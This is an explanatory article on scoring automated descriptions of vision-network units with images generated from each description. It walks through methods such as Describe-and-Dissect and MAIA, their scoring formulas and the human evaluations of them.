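# Scoring neuron descriptions with images generated from the description

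## What a neuron description claims and how generated images test it

A neural network for vision computes many thousands of intermediate numbers to turn an image into an output, such as a class name. Some of these numbers rise when the image contains a particular thing that people can name, such as a wheel or snow. A neuron description is a short text, such as "swimming shark", that states what makes one such number rise. Researchers have built programs to write these descriptions because a network has too many parts to inspect by hand. The descriptions need checking because wrong ones read as well as right ones. One check is to generate images from the description with a text-to-image model, show them to the network, and see whether they make the number rise.

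### Units and activations

A unit is a part of a network that produces one number per image, called its activation. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines units broadly, to include single neurons, channels of a convolutional network, and features found by a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that re-expresses a layer's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

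In a convolutional network such as ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, each layer slides small filters over the output of the previous layer. Each filter produces a channel, whose output is a grid of numbers called a feature map, with one value per position. The last block of ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels, and for an image of the usual size each map is 7 by 7. Testing a description requires one activation per image, which is usually the mean of these 49 values. Averaging discards position and dilutes the response to small objects. A channel that gives 9.8 at one position and zero at the other 48 has an activation of 0.2, the same as a channel that gives 0.2 everywhere. An object that fills the frame therefore tends to change the activation more than the same object shown small in a corner.

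A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches (16 pixels a side in ViT-B/16) instead of sliding filters over it. It turns each patch into a vector and adds one extra vector, the class token, which collects information for the final answer. Each layer updates all of these vectors. A unit can be one entry of the vector or one neuron in the small fully connected network inside a layer. Both kinds of unit have a value at every patch and at the class token. Researchers can average these values or use only the one at the class token. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) uses only the class token value in an example from ViT-B/16. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a study of human ratings of descriptions, takes its transformer units from the fully connected part of layer 11 in the same model.

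A description such as "swimming shark" can be read as a stronger or a weaker claim about a unit. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng adopt the stronger reading, in which a description approximates the whole function from images to activations, so a reader should be able to predict from it which images produce a high value and which do not. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, a framework for scoring descriptions with generated images, assume only that a good description names an input that strongly activates the unit. If a unit responds to both sharks and submarines, "swimming shark" is a good description of it only on the weaker reading.

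### Five ways of writing a description

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) uses Broden, a collection of photographs with labels, mostly pixel by pixel, for objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Its method, NetDissect, finds the regions where a unit's values are in its top 0.5% and picks the label whose regions have the highest intersection over union with them. Intersection over union is the area that both sets of regions cover, divided by the total area that they cover together.

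*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which describes a unit in free text instead of choosing a label. MILAN takes the 15 images that activate the unit most, masks them to show where the unit fired, and passes them to a captioning model trained on human descriptions of such image sets. It then selects the candidate caption that maximises log p(d | E) − λ log p(d), where d is the description, E is the set of masked images and λ is a weight of 0.2. The second term penalises phrases that people would write about almost any unit.

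*Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) presents FALCON, which relies on CLIP, a pair of encoders that give matching images and texts similar vectors. FALCON crops the highly activating images to the region that drives the unit, finds the closest captions in a very large collection, and ranks the words in those captions by their average CLIP similarity to the crops. It then removes words that also fit similar-looking images on which the unit's activation is low. For one unit, this removed "dog" and "white" and left "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded".

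*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) needs no image labels or captions. It uses CLIP to rate how well each word in a list, by default the 20,000 most common English words, matches each image in a set. It then picks the word with the highest SoftWPMI, a score related to MILAN's formula. A word's score rises if it matches the unit's top 100 images, with slightly more weight on the highest-ranked ones, and falls if it matches the top images of other units equally well.

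INVERT, a method by Bykov and colleagues, uses labelled photographs and needs only labels for each image, not outlines. It searches through labels joined by AND, OR and NOT for the combination with the highest AUC, which is the chance that a random image matching the combination activates the unit more than a random image that doesn't match. For one unit of the small classifier ResNet-18, the search returned "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", with an AUC of 0.96. When the description had to cover a larger share of the images, the search returned a broader formula about motor vehicles and public transport, and the AUC fell to 0.82.

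These are five different objectives, so a method's own score cannot show which of two methods has described a unit better. Comparing them requires a measure independent of both.

### Why the top-activating images are a weak test

For a long time, that outside measure was human judgment of top-activating images. Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 image patches per unit and asked whether a phrase described most of them. The CLIP-Dissect paper used ten images and a five-point scale of agreement. Its descriptions averaged 3.57, while words drawn at random from the list, tried on ten units per layer, averaged 2.61. This gap of less than one point between a working method and chance leaves little room to rank working methods against each other.

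Noisy raters are the smaller problem, since more raters would help. The images themselves cover only the upper tail of what a unit does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much that leaves out. They set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Then they asked what share of a channel's total effect falls on the images that activate it most:

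| Images counted, from the highest activation down | Share of the channel's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 (as in MILAN) | 0.258% |
| Top 100 (as in CLIP-Dissect) | 1.522% |
| Top 10% | 31.42% |
| Top 50% | 77.46% |

Each of the top 15 images matters about nine times as much as the average image, but there are very few of them. The measure adds up absolute changes, both helpful and harmful, so it does not show that the remaining effect follows a pattern a person could name. Sometimes the effect does follow one. For example, one unit in the last block responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, and a description written from its top images would leave out the dogs.

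Checking a description against images further down the ranking helps only to a limited extent. In the CLIP-Dissect paper, descriptions matched images from a unit's top 0.1% quite well, but images from the top 1% and top 5% often showed something only loosely related. Part of this mismatch is weak evidence about the units, because each ImageNet class has only 50 of the 50,000 validation images, or 0.1%. Even a perfect detector of one class would therefore have other things in its top 1%. Descriptions of colours, which occur in far more photographs, matched these lower-ranked images better.

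Even among the top images, a small sample can mislead. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) warns that the usual nine images may reflect only one of several kinds of feature that a unit prefers. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) points out that someone could deliberately build a network in which a unit's top images do not match what it usually selects for.

Checking a description against highly activating images is also circular, because MILAN, FALCON and CLIP-Dissect all write the description from such images. The rater is largely checking whether the captioning went well. Oikarinen and colleagues ask for separate data for writing and for testing. They also show that this kind of rating measures only recall, the share of highly activating images that fit the description. A description that is too broad can therefore still score well. If a unit responds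 only to sharks, all of its top images show an animal, so "animal" gets perfect recall.

### Why labelled photographs do not solve it

A description can be tested by comparing the neuron's activations on photographs that fit it with its activations on photographs that don't. INVERT already does this for a fixed vocabulary. But a concept without a label can't be scored, as Bau and colleagues note of Broden, and free-form descriptions usually have no matching label. ImageNet has classes for several kinds of shark but none for swimming. The MILAN paper opens with a unit that activates on patches of grass near animals but not on grass without animals nearby. Someone would have to collect both sets of photographs for that unit, and then new sets for each new description.

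Two methods partly solve this problem. The first compares descriptions of a classifier's output units with the names of the classes those units stand for, but it leaves out the hidden layers, whose units are the ones that need describing. The second uses a model like CLIP to score how well each photograph fits the text. Oikarinen and Weng do this in their work on linear explanations, and they require the scoring model to differ from the one that produced the description, because an error shared by both would otherwise earn a high score.

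### Making the test inputs from the description

A third way to test a description is to generate inputs that fit it. This was done for language models before the image versions covered here. *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called SASC, short for Summarize and Score. A text module is anything that maps a text to a number, such as a neuron in a language model or a fitted model of a brain region. SASC runs many three-word phrases through the module, draws 30 at random from the 50 with the highest response, and has GPT-3 propose five explanations of what they have in common. For each explanation, GPT-3 then writes ten related sentences and ten unrelated ones. The score is the module's mean response to the related sentences minus its mean response to the unrelated ones, divided by the standard deviation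 of its responses to ordinary text. SASC returns the explanation with the highest score.

To test this, Singh and colleagues built 54 artificial modules, each of which responds to texts close in meaning to a known key phrase such as "related to math". SASC recovered 88% of the key phrases, compared with 75% without the scoring step. With heavy noise added to the responses from which it drew its candidates, SASC recovered 68%, compared with 46% without scoring, so the generated sentences help most when the first guesses are poor. Explanations with higher scores were also more often correct. This is good evidence for the principle, but on easy cases, because each artificial module responds to a single idea and real units often do not. On components of the language model BERT, SASC's explanations scored higher than human-written ones 61% of the time, but this result deserves less weight because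 SASC chooses its explanations by that score and the human writers did not.

Applying the idea to vision requires an image generator, usually a diffusion model. During training, a network receives captioned images with random noise added and learns to estimate the noise. To produce a new image, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the noise it estimates. The estimate depends on the prompt, so the resulting image fits the text. Different starting noise gives a different image, so one prompt can yield ten or fifty. Stable Diffusion carries out these steps on a compressed representation of the image, so it needs much less computation than other diffusion models, according to Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*. They use it in Describe-and-Dissect, a labelling method that generates images to choose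 among its own candidate descriptions.

With such a model, an experimenter can test the description "swimming shark" by putting the words into a prompt, generating a set of images, running them through the network and recording the unit's activation on each. The experimenter also records the unit's activations on a set of comparison images, and a formula turns the two sets of activations into a score. No one has to look at the images, and none of them were used to write the description, unless the labelling method itself used generated images.

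Generated images also reverse the direction of the test. Rating top-activating images means starting with high activations and checking for the concept, whereas this method starts with the concept and measures the activation. It therefore suits the weaker of the two claims a description can make, that the concept activates the unit. It doesn't show what else the unit responds to, so "skiing" could pass as a description of the unit for snow and dog-like animals even though it leaves out the animals.

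Every version of the test has to settle four things, and each can change the verdict.

The first step is to choose a prompt for the image generator. This choice matters because the description alone, "a painting of [description]" and "a realistic photo of a close up of [description]" produce visibly different images, and the network being tested was usually trained on photographs.

The score depends on the image generator, which can produce only what its training prepared it for. Kopf and colleagues give "white objects" as an example of abstract text that text-to-image models may handle badly. A low score can therefore come from either a wrong description or a bad picture, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

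The meaning of a high score depends on the comparison images. CoSy uses natural photographs of many classes, whereas Describe-and-Dissect compares images made from rival descriptions of the same unit. Nearly every picture of a swimming shark is full of blue water, so the description "swimming shark" could easily score highly for a unit that responds to blue water if the comparison images are a mixed set of photographs. Using pictures of other sea animals for comparison would expose the mistake. If the comparison images are real and the test images synthetic, the score could in principle also be high because the unit responds to the synthetic look.

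The last step is to compute the score. A difference between mean activations, as in SASC, grows with the strength of the response, and a few extreme images can dominate it. AUC measures only how often a generated image activates the neuron more than a comparison image does, so a small but consistent difference scores as high as a large one.

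## Describe-and-Dissect: choosing between candidate descriptions

Describe-and-Dissect writes five possible descriptions of a unit, then generates images from each to decide which one to keep. Bai, Iyer and colleagues first posted the paper in March 2024, and the final version appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. The method passes images and text between an existing image captioner, language model and image generator, so it requires no training, and a user can replace any of the three with a newer model.

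### From photographs to five candidates

The method starts with a collection of photographs, which in most of the experiments is the ImageNet validation set combined with Broden. For each photograph, it records the unit's mean activation over the feature map.

A captioner given a whole photograph may describe the wrong part of it, so Describe-and-Dissect also takes the photographs that activate the unit most strongly and crops them to the regions that drive it. It finds those regions by applying Otsu's method, a standard way of separating foreground from background, to the unit's feature map. Otsu's method chooses the threshold that maximises W_b × W_f × (μ_b − μ_f)², where W_b and W_f are the shares of the map below and above the threshold, and μ_b and μ_f are the mean values of those parts. Describe-and-Dissect then draws a box around each region above the threshold and crops the largest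 boxes, skipping any that overlap too much with one already cropped.

Describe-and-Dissect adds the crops to the set of whole photographs and selects the images that activate the unit most. FALCON uses only crops, so it misses concepts that fill a scene. CLIP-Dissect does not use information about where in the image the unit activated.

BLIP, an image-to-text model, writes a caption for each selected image. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo then strips needless detail from the captions and looks for what they have in common. The prompt specifies a label of one to five words that covers most of the captions, not necessarily all, and includes two worked examples. In one, captions about a girl in a red tractor, a toy car on a red ottoman and a red Chevrolet lead to the label "red-themed scenes". This stage produces five candidate descriptions.

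### Ranking the candidates

Stable Diffusion makes ten images from each candidate, fifty in all. The method runs the images through the network and ranks all fifty by the unit's activation, with rank 1 the highest, so each candidate gets ten ranks. Bai and colleagues generate new images because the original photographs may contain coincidences, such as blue water behind every shark.

The paper tries several formulas for turning ten ranks into a score. The simplest, called Mean, is the average rank with a minus sign in front, so that a higher score is better. TopK Squared uses only a candidate's five best ranks, h₁ to h₅:

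TopK Squared = −(h₁² + h₂² + h₃² + h₄² + h₅²) / 5

Image Products compares pictures with pictures. It takes the generated images that activate the unit most for a given candidate and uses CLIP to measure how closely they resemble the unit's original top-activating images, averaging the cosine similarity over all pairs. Since this number hardly depends on how strongly the generated images activate the unit, the paper uses it only in combination with TopK Squared:

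Combined score = (5 − r) × s

Here r is the candidate's rank among the five under TopK Squared, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and s is its Image Products score. The paper's experiments use this combination by default.

The following example uses invented ranks and similarities for a single unit:

| Candidate | Ranks of its ten images | Mean rank | Mean square of best five | Weight (5 − r) | Image similarity s | Combined score |
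|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| swimming shark | 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 30, 41, 44, 47, 50 | 23.1 | 20.6 | 4 | 0.70 | 2.80 |
| ocean animals | 4, 6, 7, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 16 | 10.2 | 56.4 | 3 | 0.74 | 2.22 |
| blue water | 15, 17, 18, 19, 20, 21, 22, 23, 24, 25 | 20.4 | 319.8 | 2 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| large fish | 26, 27, 28, 29, 31, 32, 33, 34, 35, 36 | 31.1 | 798.2 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| boats | 37, 38, 39, 40, 42, 43, 45, 46, 48, 49 | 42.7 | 1,539.6 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

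Mean would rank "ocean animals" first, "blue water" second and "swimming shark" third. TopK Squared ranks "swimming shark" first because it ignores the five shark images that barely activated the unit. Whether it should ignore them depends on why they failed. If Stable Diffusion drew them badly, dropping them is right. But if they are good pictures of swimming sharks, the unit responds to only half of such pictures, and TopK Squared discards the evidence of that.

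In the combined score, the weights are always 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The second-placed candidate wins only if 3 × s₂ > 4 × s₁, so its image similarity must exceed the leader's by more than a third. In the example, "ocean animals" would need a similarity above 0.93. The third-placed candidate needs more than twice the leader's similarity, the fourth needs more than four times, and the last cannot win. CLIP similarities are often close together, so the candidate ranked first by activation probably wins in most cases.

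The weights also don't reflect the size of the lead. A candidate that barely comes first gets the same weight of 4 as one whose images fill the top ten places. In a near-tie, the formula therefore gives the leader a large advantage that its activations don't justify.

Image Products also works against the purpose of generating images, because it favors ones that resemble the original top-activating images, including any background they share. If all the originals show blue water, generated images of blue water get a higher similarity score whether or not water activates the unit. The weights limit this effect, since similarity can rarely change the order set by activation.

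### What a win among five candidates leaves open

The fifty images always receive ranks from 1 to 50, however weakly they activate the unit. One candidate therefore wins even if all five are wrong and no image activates the unit much. The winner's score doesn't reveal this, because it only compares the candidate with four others that may be just as bad. A candidate whose ten images rank 1 to 10 has a mean rank of 5.5 whether those images activate the unit strongly or only slightly more than the others do.

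The candidates are also likely to share errors, since one language model wrote them all from one set of captions. When Bai and colleagues tested replacing BLIP with its successor, BLIP-2, four of the five candidates for one unit in an early layer were "patterns and textures" and the other was "patterned surfaces". The normal pipeline had described the same unit as "grid patterns and related items", but none of the BLIP-2 candidates mentioned grids, so no ranking of them could have produced that description. For another unit, all five candidates were "school bus transportation", apart from capital letters and full stops, so it made no difference which one was selected.

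An experimenter could expose some of these failures by adding baseline images unrelated to any candidate and requiring the winner to score higher than them. CoSy makes this kind of comparison, and later work on LINE, another labelling method, applied it to Describe-and-Dissect's output.

Comparing generated images only with each other has an advantage because all fifty come from the same generator. If a unit responds to their synthetic look, every candidate benefits about equally. Bai and colleagues also argue that unusual images are fair test material, because a unit described as "car" should activate on all kinds of cars, and if it does not, a more specific description would be better. That is reasonable for images that show a car, but it does not help when Stable Diffusion can draw one candidate well and another badly, because the ranking then partly measures how easy each description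 is to draw.

The lack of a baseline matters more in an extension that gives a unit several descriptions. Many units respond to unrelated things, and for these the extended method keeps the top few candidates instead of one. For example, one unit in layer 2 of ResNet-50 received descriptions covering polka dots, metal textures and the textures' mostly black-and-white coloring. The method drops a runner-up if its CLIP similarity to a higher-ranked description exceeds 0.81. This rule doesn't remove descriptions that activate the unit too weakly, so a second description may be kept only because three others did worse.

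### What the selection step adds

Bai and colleagues tested whether choosing among candidates improves the result by running the pipeline with and without the selection step. They took 50 random units at the end of each of ResNet-50's four main blocks, which they call layers 1 to 4, and had volunteers rate each description twice on a scale from 1 to 5, for a total of 400 ratings. In a separate test with the same design, they compared the scoring functions, excluding units that the raters found uninterpretable, which left 276 evaluations. The volunteers did not know which version had produced which description.

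| Average rating | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without selection | 3.54 | 3.77 | 4.00 | 4.02 | 3.84 |
| With selection (combined score) | 3.54 | 4.00 | 4.24 | 4.13 | 3.97 |
| Scoring test: Mean | 3.95 | 3.92 | 4.14 | 3.82 | 3.95 |
| Scoring test: TopK Squared | 3.73 | 3.91 | 4.23 | 3.80 | 3.91 |
| Scoring test: combined score | 3.77 | 3.94 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.93 |

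Selection raised the average by 0.13 points but made no difference in layer 1. Bai and colleagues suggest that this is because the first layer detects simple things, such as colours and textures, for which the five candidates tend to be similar. The gains were clearest where the language model had produced a vague description. For one unit in layer 2, selection replaced "visual elements" with "colorful festive settings".

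The paper gives no error margins for this test. Ratings in its larger crowdsourced study had a standard deviation of about 0.9, judging by the error margins reported there. With the same spread, an average of 400 ratings would have a standard error of about 0.05. A gain of 0.13 would then be about twice its standard error, so a small benefit is likely but not certain.

The second and last rows of the table give a rougher idea of the noise. Both rows are for the full pipeline, with the same scoring function and the same four layers, but the ratings differ by 0.23 in layer 1 and 0.35 in layer 4. Excluding uninterpretable units could explain part of this, but not the lower rating in layer 4, since the exclusion should raise ratings. Differences this large are a reason not to give much weight to the gain in any single layer.

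Raters scored the three scoring functions within 0.04 points of each other, and Bai and colleagues conclude that the method does not depend on the choice. The result also suggests that Image Products contributes little, since TopK Squared did almost as well without it, and Mean did slightly better than both. The scores could be this close because the formulas usually pick the same candidate, even though they disagree sharply in the shark example, or because the five candidates are usually about equally good. In either case, most of the method's quality comes from the captions and the summary, which scored 3.84 without any generated images.

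This modest gain requires fifty diffusion images per unit. The whole pipeline takes about 38.8 seconds per unit on a Tesla V100, a data-centre graphics card from 2017. At that speed, the 2,048 channels of ResNet-50's last block take about 22 hours. Bai and colleagues note that they did not optimise the code for speed, and the work divides easily among several cards.

The selection step can also be used with other methods. Network Dissection, MILAN and CLIP-Dissect all score many possible descriptions before choosing one, so the same ranking could be used to choose among the best few from any of them. Bai and colleagues propose this but did not test it. Testing it would show more clearly what generated images add, because those methods' candidates would probably differ from each other more than five summaries of the same captions do.

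### How the descriptions go wrong

Several of the documented failures come from experiments in which Bai and colleagues removed or replaced one part of the pipeline. Without GPT-3.5, the raw captions became the candidates, and a unit that responded to orange things was described as "a pile of oranges", which fitted only one of its top images. For another unit, BLIP produced a caption that repeated itself, and the selected description was "black and white che che...". In both cases, there was no better candidate to select.

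Describe-and-Dissect also tested replacing BLIP's captions with the closest single words from CLIP-Dissect's list of 20,000. For the classifier's output units, where the correct description is the class name, this only slightly lowered the descriptions' average similarity to that name. But the single words sometimes gave GPT-3.5 too little information to produce a description. The final description of the output unit for Ibizan hounds began "as an ai language model, i cannot provide any additional information", and the one for hummingbirds was a request for more context.

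Describe-and-Dissect gave sentences like these to Stable Diffusion as prompts and ranked the resulting images like any others. A test against unrelated images might have flagged these sentences, but the method compared five similar replies with each other and had to choose one.

The complete pipeline avoided those two errors, but it described the Ibizan hound unit as "dogs and their activities". This is true but much too broad, since ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog. When the researchers replaced ImageNet and Broden with CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the method described units in the later layers with phrases such as "objects with verticality and roundness" and "keyboard and backgrounds", the second of which could apply to almost any photograph.

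All of the method's information about a unit passes through captions, so it will probably miss purely visual properties that captions seldom mention, such as contrast or position in the frame. Another weakness, shared with MILAN, FALCON and CLIP-Dissect, is that it uses only highly activating images.

### The crowdsourced comparison

The main evidence that Describe-and-Dissect beats earlier methods is a study with crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Bai and colleagues compared it with Network Dissection, MILAN and CLIP-Dissect on 200 random units in each of the four layers of ResNet-50, and on 50 in each layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise places. Each worker saw a unit's ten top-activating images with one description from each method, rated every description from 1 to 5, and picked the best. Three workers judged each unit, for 8 cents each.

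The researchers discarded a response if the description picked as best was not among those the worker had rated highest. This left 1,744 of 2,400 responses for ResNet-50 and 443 of 600 for ResNet-18, or about 73% and 74%. The filter is a weak one. A worker who clicked at random would pass it 36% of the time, and one who gave all four descriptions the same rating would always pass. Careless answers of this kind mostly shrink the differences between methods, so they do not explain the gaps in the results, averaged here over the four layers:

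| Method | Mean rating, ResNet-50 | Selected as best, ResNet-50 | Mean rating, ResNet-18 | Selected as best, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe-and-Dissect | 4.15 | 50.89% | 4.15 | 54.59% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.67 | 23.11% | 3.52 | 19.38% |
| MILAN | 3.21 | 13.29% | 3.14 | 13.33% |
| Network Dissection | 3.14 | 12.71% | 3.33 | 12.70% |

Describe-and-Dissect came first in every layer of both networks, and workers chose it more than twice as often as CLIP-Dissect on average. Its lead in ratings, about half a point on ResNet-50, is several times larger than the gain from the selection step, so the captions and summaries must account for most of the lead.

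Raters saw images chosen the same way Describe-and-Dissect chooses them, by highest mean activation, and from the same collection of photographs that it had captioned. The usual circularity of such ratings therefore favours Describe-and-Dissect, which is built to summarise these pictures. MILAN ranks images by the highest single value in the feature map and describes the region where the unit fired, but the raters saw neither those images nor those regions. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that choosing images MILAN's way would probably have suited it better, and advise readers to take such comparisons "with a grain of salt". CLIP-Dissect is not at the same disadvantage, because its own human study also used mean activation.

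### Tests beyond the top-activating images

Two smaller comparisons in the paper avoid this problem, but they compare Describe-and-Dissect only with MILAN. On the 1,000 output units of ResNet-50, Describe-and-Dissect's descriptions were closer to the class names, with an average CLIP similarity of 0.760 against 0.708 for MILAN. The gap was wider when similarity was measured with a second language model, mpnet (0.459 against 0.279). Bai and colleagues left out CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection because those methods' fixed vocabularies can contain the class names, which would have given them an unfair advantage.

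The other comparison used descriptions to find units that could recognise new classes. For each class in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the researchers picked the layer 4 unit whose description was closest to the class name. They then measured how well that unit's activation separated photographs of the class from other photographs. With Describe-and-Dissect's descriptions, the average AUC was 0.70 on CIFAR-10 and 0.74 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.59 and 0.65 for MILAN. This is better evidence than the ratings because it tests whether a description predicts activations on photographs that weren't used to write it. However, it covers only the units whose descriptions best matched a class name, so it provides little evidence about the rest of the layer.

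Bai and colleagues compared the methods' output with human-written descriptions collected for MILAN, using 103 units on which at least two of the three human descriptions roughly agreed. Describe-and-Dissect had the highest CLIP similarity of the methods, at 0.777, but describing every unit with the single word "depictions" scored 0.786. The human descriptions differed so much from each other that a nearly meaningless description scored highest. Bai and colleagues concluded that these descriptions should not be used to rank methods.

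A later study from the same laboratory, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the first version of *Beyond Top Activations*, tested the crowdsourced result more rigorously. The researchers showed raters photographs from across the full activation range and asked them to mark the ones that contained the described concept. They used these marks to estimate the correlation between the concept's presence and the unit's activation over all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They tested 100 random units from layer 4 of ResNet-50 and 100 from a late layer of ViT-B/16. For Describe-and-Dissect, they replaced GPT-3.5 with the open model Llama 3.1, citing earlier evidence that Llama 3.1's predecessor already did the job better than GPT-3.5.

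Describe-and-Dissect lost its lead over CLIP-Dissect, with an average correlation of 0.120 compared with 0.160 over both networks and two ways of combining the ratings. On ResNet-50, Describe-and-Dissect was ahead by 0.158 to 0.150 when the estimate used only human ratings, and behind by 0.166 to 0.182 when it also used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. With standard errors of about 0.01, neither gap means much. On the transformer, CLIP-Dissect was clearly better, by 0.123 to 0.067 without SigLIP and by 0.186 to 0.090 with it. The best method in the study, which fits its descriptions to the full range of activations, averaged only 0.195.

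Both human studies can be right. Describe-and-Dissect summarises a unit's top images better than CLIP-Dissect does, but that advantage does not carry over to predicting the unit's activation on other images. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest this is because descriptions written from the top images are often too specific to cover weaker activations, and because pipelines built on language models vary more in quality from unit to unit. Selecting descriptions with generated images does not correct the excessive specificity and may make it worse. A narrow description yields ten pictures that all resemble the unit's top images, while a broader and more accurate one also yields pictures that activate the unit moderately and so rank lower.

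## MAIA: images generated from predicted and neutral prompts

Describe-and-Dissect only ranks descriptions against each other, but the test of MAIA's descriptions adds a baseline. In MAIA (Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent), a language model that can also read images runs experiments on a unit and then describes it. To score the descriptions, *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Shaham and colleagues, 2024) compares a unit's activations on two sets of generated images, one showing what the description predicts and the other showing unrelated things.

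### How MAIA reaches a description

In MAIA, GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, writes short Python programs that call a fixed set of tools. One tool returns the 15 ImageNet validation images that activate the neuron most. Others generate an image from a prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.5 or change one thing in an image. After each experiment, GPT-4V receives the activations and the image regions that caused them, revises its list of hypotheses and writes the next program. When it is confident, it returns a long description and a short label.

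MAIA can generate new images to separate things that usually occur together. For a unit that seemed to respond to bow ties, it generated images of a bow tie on a pet and on a child to see whether the wearer mattered.

The agent can also stop testing too early, which a fixed pipeline can't do. In one case it generated an underwater image that activated the unit more than any of the photographs had, then wrote a description specific to that image without testing anything else. Its instructions may encourage this, because it is supposed to revise its hypotheses only when new images activate the unit more than earlier ones did. Under this rule, the agent doesn't revise a hypothesis when an image that should have activated the unit fails to, although that is also evidence.

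### From a description to a score

The test compares descriptions of the same unit from MAIA, a human expert, and MILAN, which captions the unit's top-activating images. A new instance of GPT-4, with no record of MAIA's experiments, writes 14 prompts for each description, seven for images that should activate the unit and seven for neutral images. This gives 42 prompts per unit. For the description "intricate masks", the first group includes a Venetian mask and a tribal mask, and the second includes a red bus and a field of flowers.

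For each description, another GPT-4 instance then picks, from all 42 prompts, the seven that fit best and the seven that fit least. A description can therefore end up with prompts that GPT-4 wrote for a competing description.

An image generator makes images from the prompts, apparently one for each. Shaham and colleagues don't name the generator in their account of the test, but it is presumably Stable Diffusion 1.5, the one MAIA uses. The test averages the unit's activations separately over the seven best-fitting images and the seven worst-fitting ones. A good description produces a high average on the best-fitting images and a low one on the worst-fitting. Oikarinen and colleagues class this as a variant of the mean activation difference.

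The documentation that MAIA receives defines a unit's activation as its highest value anywhere in the image, whereas Describe-and-Dissect takes the mean over positions. If the test also uses the maximum, a small mask in a corner can count as much as one that fills the frame. The test averages raw activations without dividing by a standard deviation, so units with large activations have more influence on a network's average.

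### Results on three networks

Shaham and colleagues tested 100 random units in each of three networks: ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-50; DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels; and a ResNet-50 that serves as CLIP's image encoder. Eight interpretability researchers described a quarter of the units, one person per unit, using the same tools as MAIA. They ran a median of seven rounds of experiments per unit and a maximum of 39.

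Each cell below shows the average activation on predicted images minus the average on neutral images:

| Network | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 − 1.42 = 1.57 | 3.50 − 1.33 = 2.17 | 4.15 − 1.34 = 2.81 |
| DINO | 1.03 − (−0.32) = 1.35 | 1.93 − (−0.22) = 2.15 | 2.75 − (−0.55) = 3.30 |
| CLIP encoder | 2.79 − 1.74 = 1.05 | 3.41 − 1.75 = 1.66 | 3.29 − 1.89 = 1.40 |

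For DINO, the table uses averages recomputed from the paper's results for each layer, weighted by the number of units in each. The averages printed in the paper, 1.93 and 0.54 for MAIA and 1.97 and −0.23 for the experts, don't agree with those results. With the printed figures, MAIA's gap on DINO would be 1.39, hardly better than MILAN's 1.35.

With the corrected figures, MAIA beats MILAN by 0.6 to 0.8 on every network. Shaham and colleagues also conclude that MAIA often performs about as well as the experts. That holds on the CLIP encoder, where MAIA scores slightly higher, but the experts score clearly higher on the other two networks. The comparison is rough because the experts' averages cover about 25 units per network while MAIA's cover all 100, and the results table gives no error margins.

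Most of MAIA's advantage over MILAN comes from one layer in each network:

| Layer | Units | Gap, MILAN | Gap, MAIA | Gap, human experts | Share of MAIA's lead over MILAN in that network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, last block | 30 | 3.37 | 5.36 | 5.90 | 99% |
| DINO, layer 9 | 25 | 4.65 | 7.12 | 9.70 | 77% |
| CLIP encoder, last block | 40 | 2.26 | 3.51 | 3.63 | 84% |

In the first two blocks of ResNet-152, by contrast, the gaps are about 0.1 or less for MILAN and MAIA, and slightly negative for the experts. In the first two blocks of the CLIP encoder, the gaps for the experts are −0.50 and −0.59, so images that fitted the experts' descriptions activated the units less than unrelated images did.

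The neutral images show this failure, but its cause is less clear. The descriptions may be wrong, or the units may respond to edges and textures that are as common in an image of a red bus as in any other image. In that case, even a correct description would score near zero.

### Units whose true selectivity is known

The researchers also built artificial units whose correct descriptions are known. Each unit passes an image to Grounded DINO, which detects the object named in a text, and to SAM, which outlines it. If Grounded DINO finds the object, the unit's activation is the detector's score for the match. Of the 88 units listed in the paper, 45 respond to one concept, such as "tail", 24 respond to either of two, such as "dog" or "car", and 19 respond to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash.

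Crowdworkers saw the true concept with two descriptions and chose the one that matched it better. They preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's in 73% of trials, the experts' to MILAN's in 83%, and MAIA's to the experts' in 53%. The paper describes the last figure as a slight preference for MAIA, with a confidence interval of ±0.1 percentage points. That interval looks far too narrow. The experts described a quarter of the artificial units, or about 22, and ten crowdworkers made each comparison, for about 220 choices in total. The margin of error on 220 independent choices is about 7 points, so the result is consistent with a tie.

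MAIA's lead over MILAN is much too large to be noise, and this evidence doesn't depend on generated test images. But it covers only easy concepts, because the researchers kept those that the detector could find reliably. They note that the detector can't imitate units that detect edges, or a pattern such as the spokes shared by flowers and bicycle wheels.

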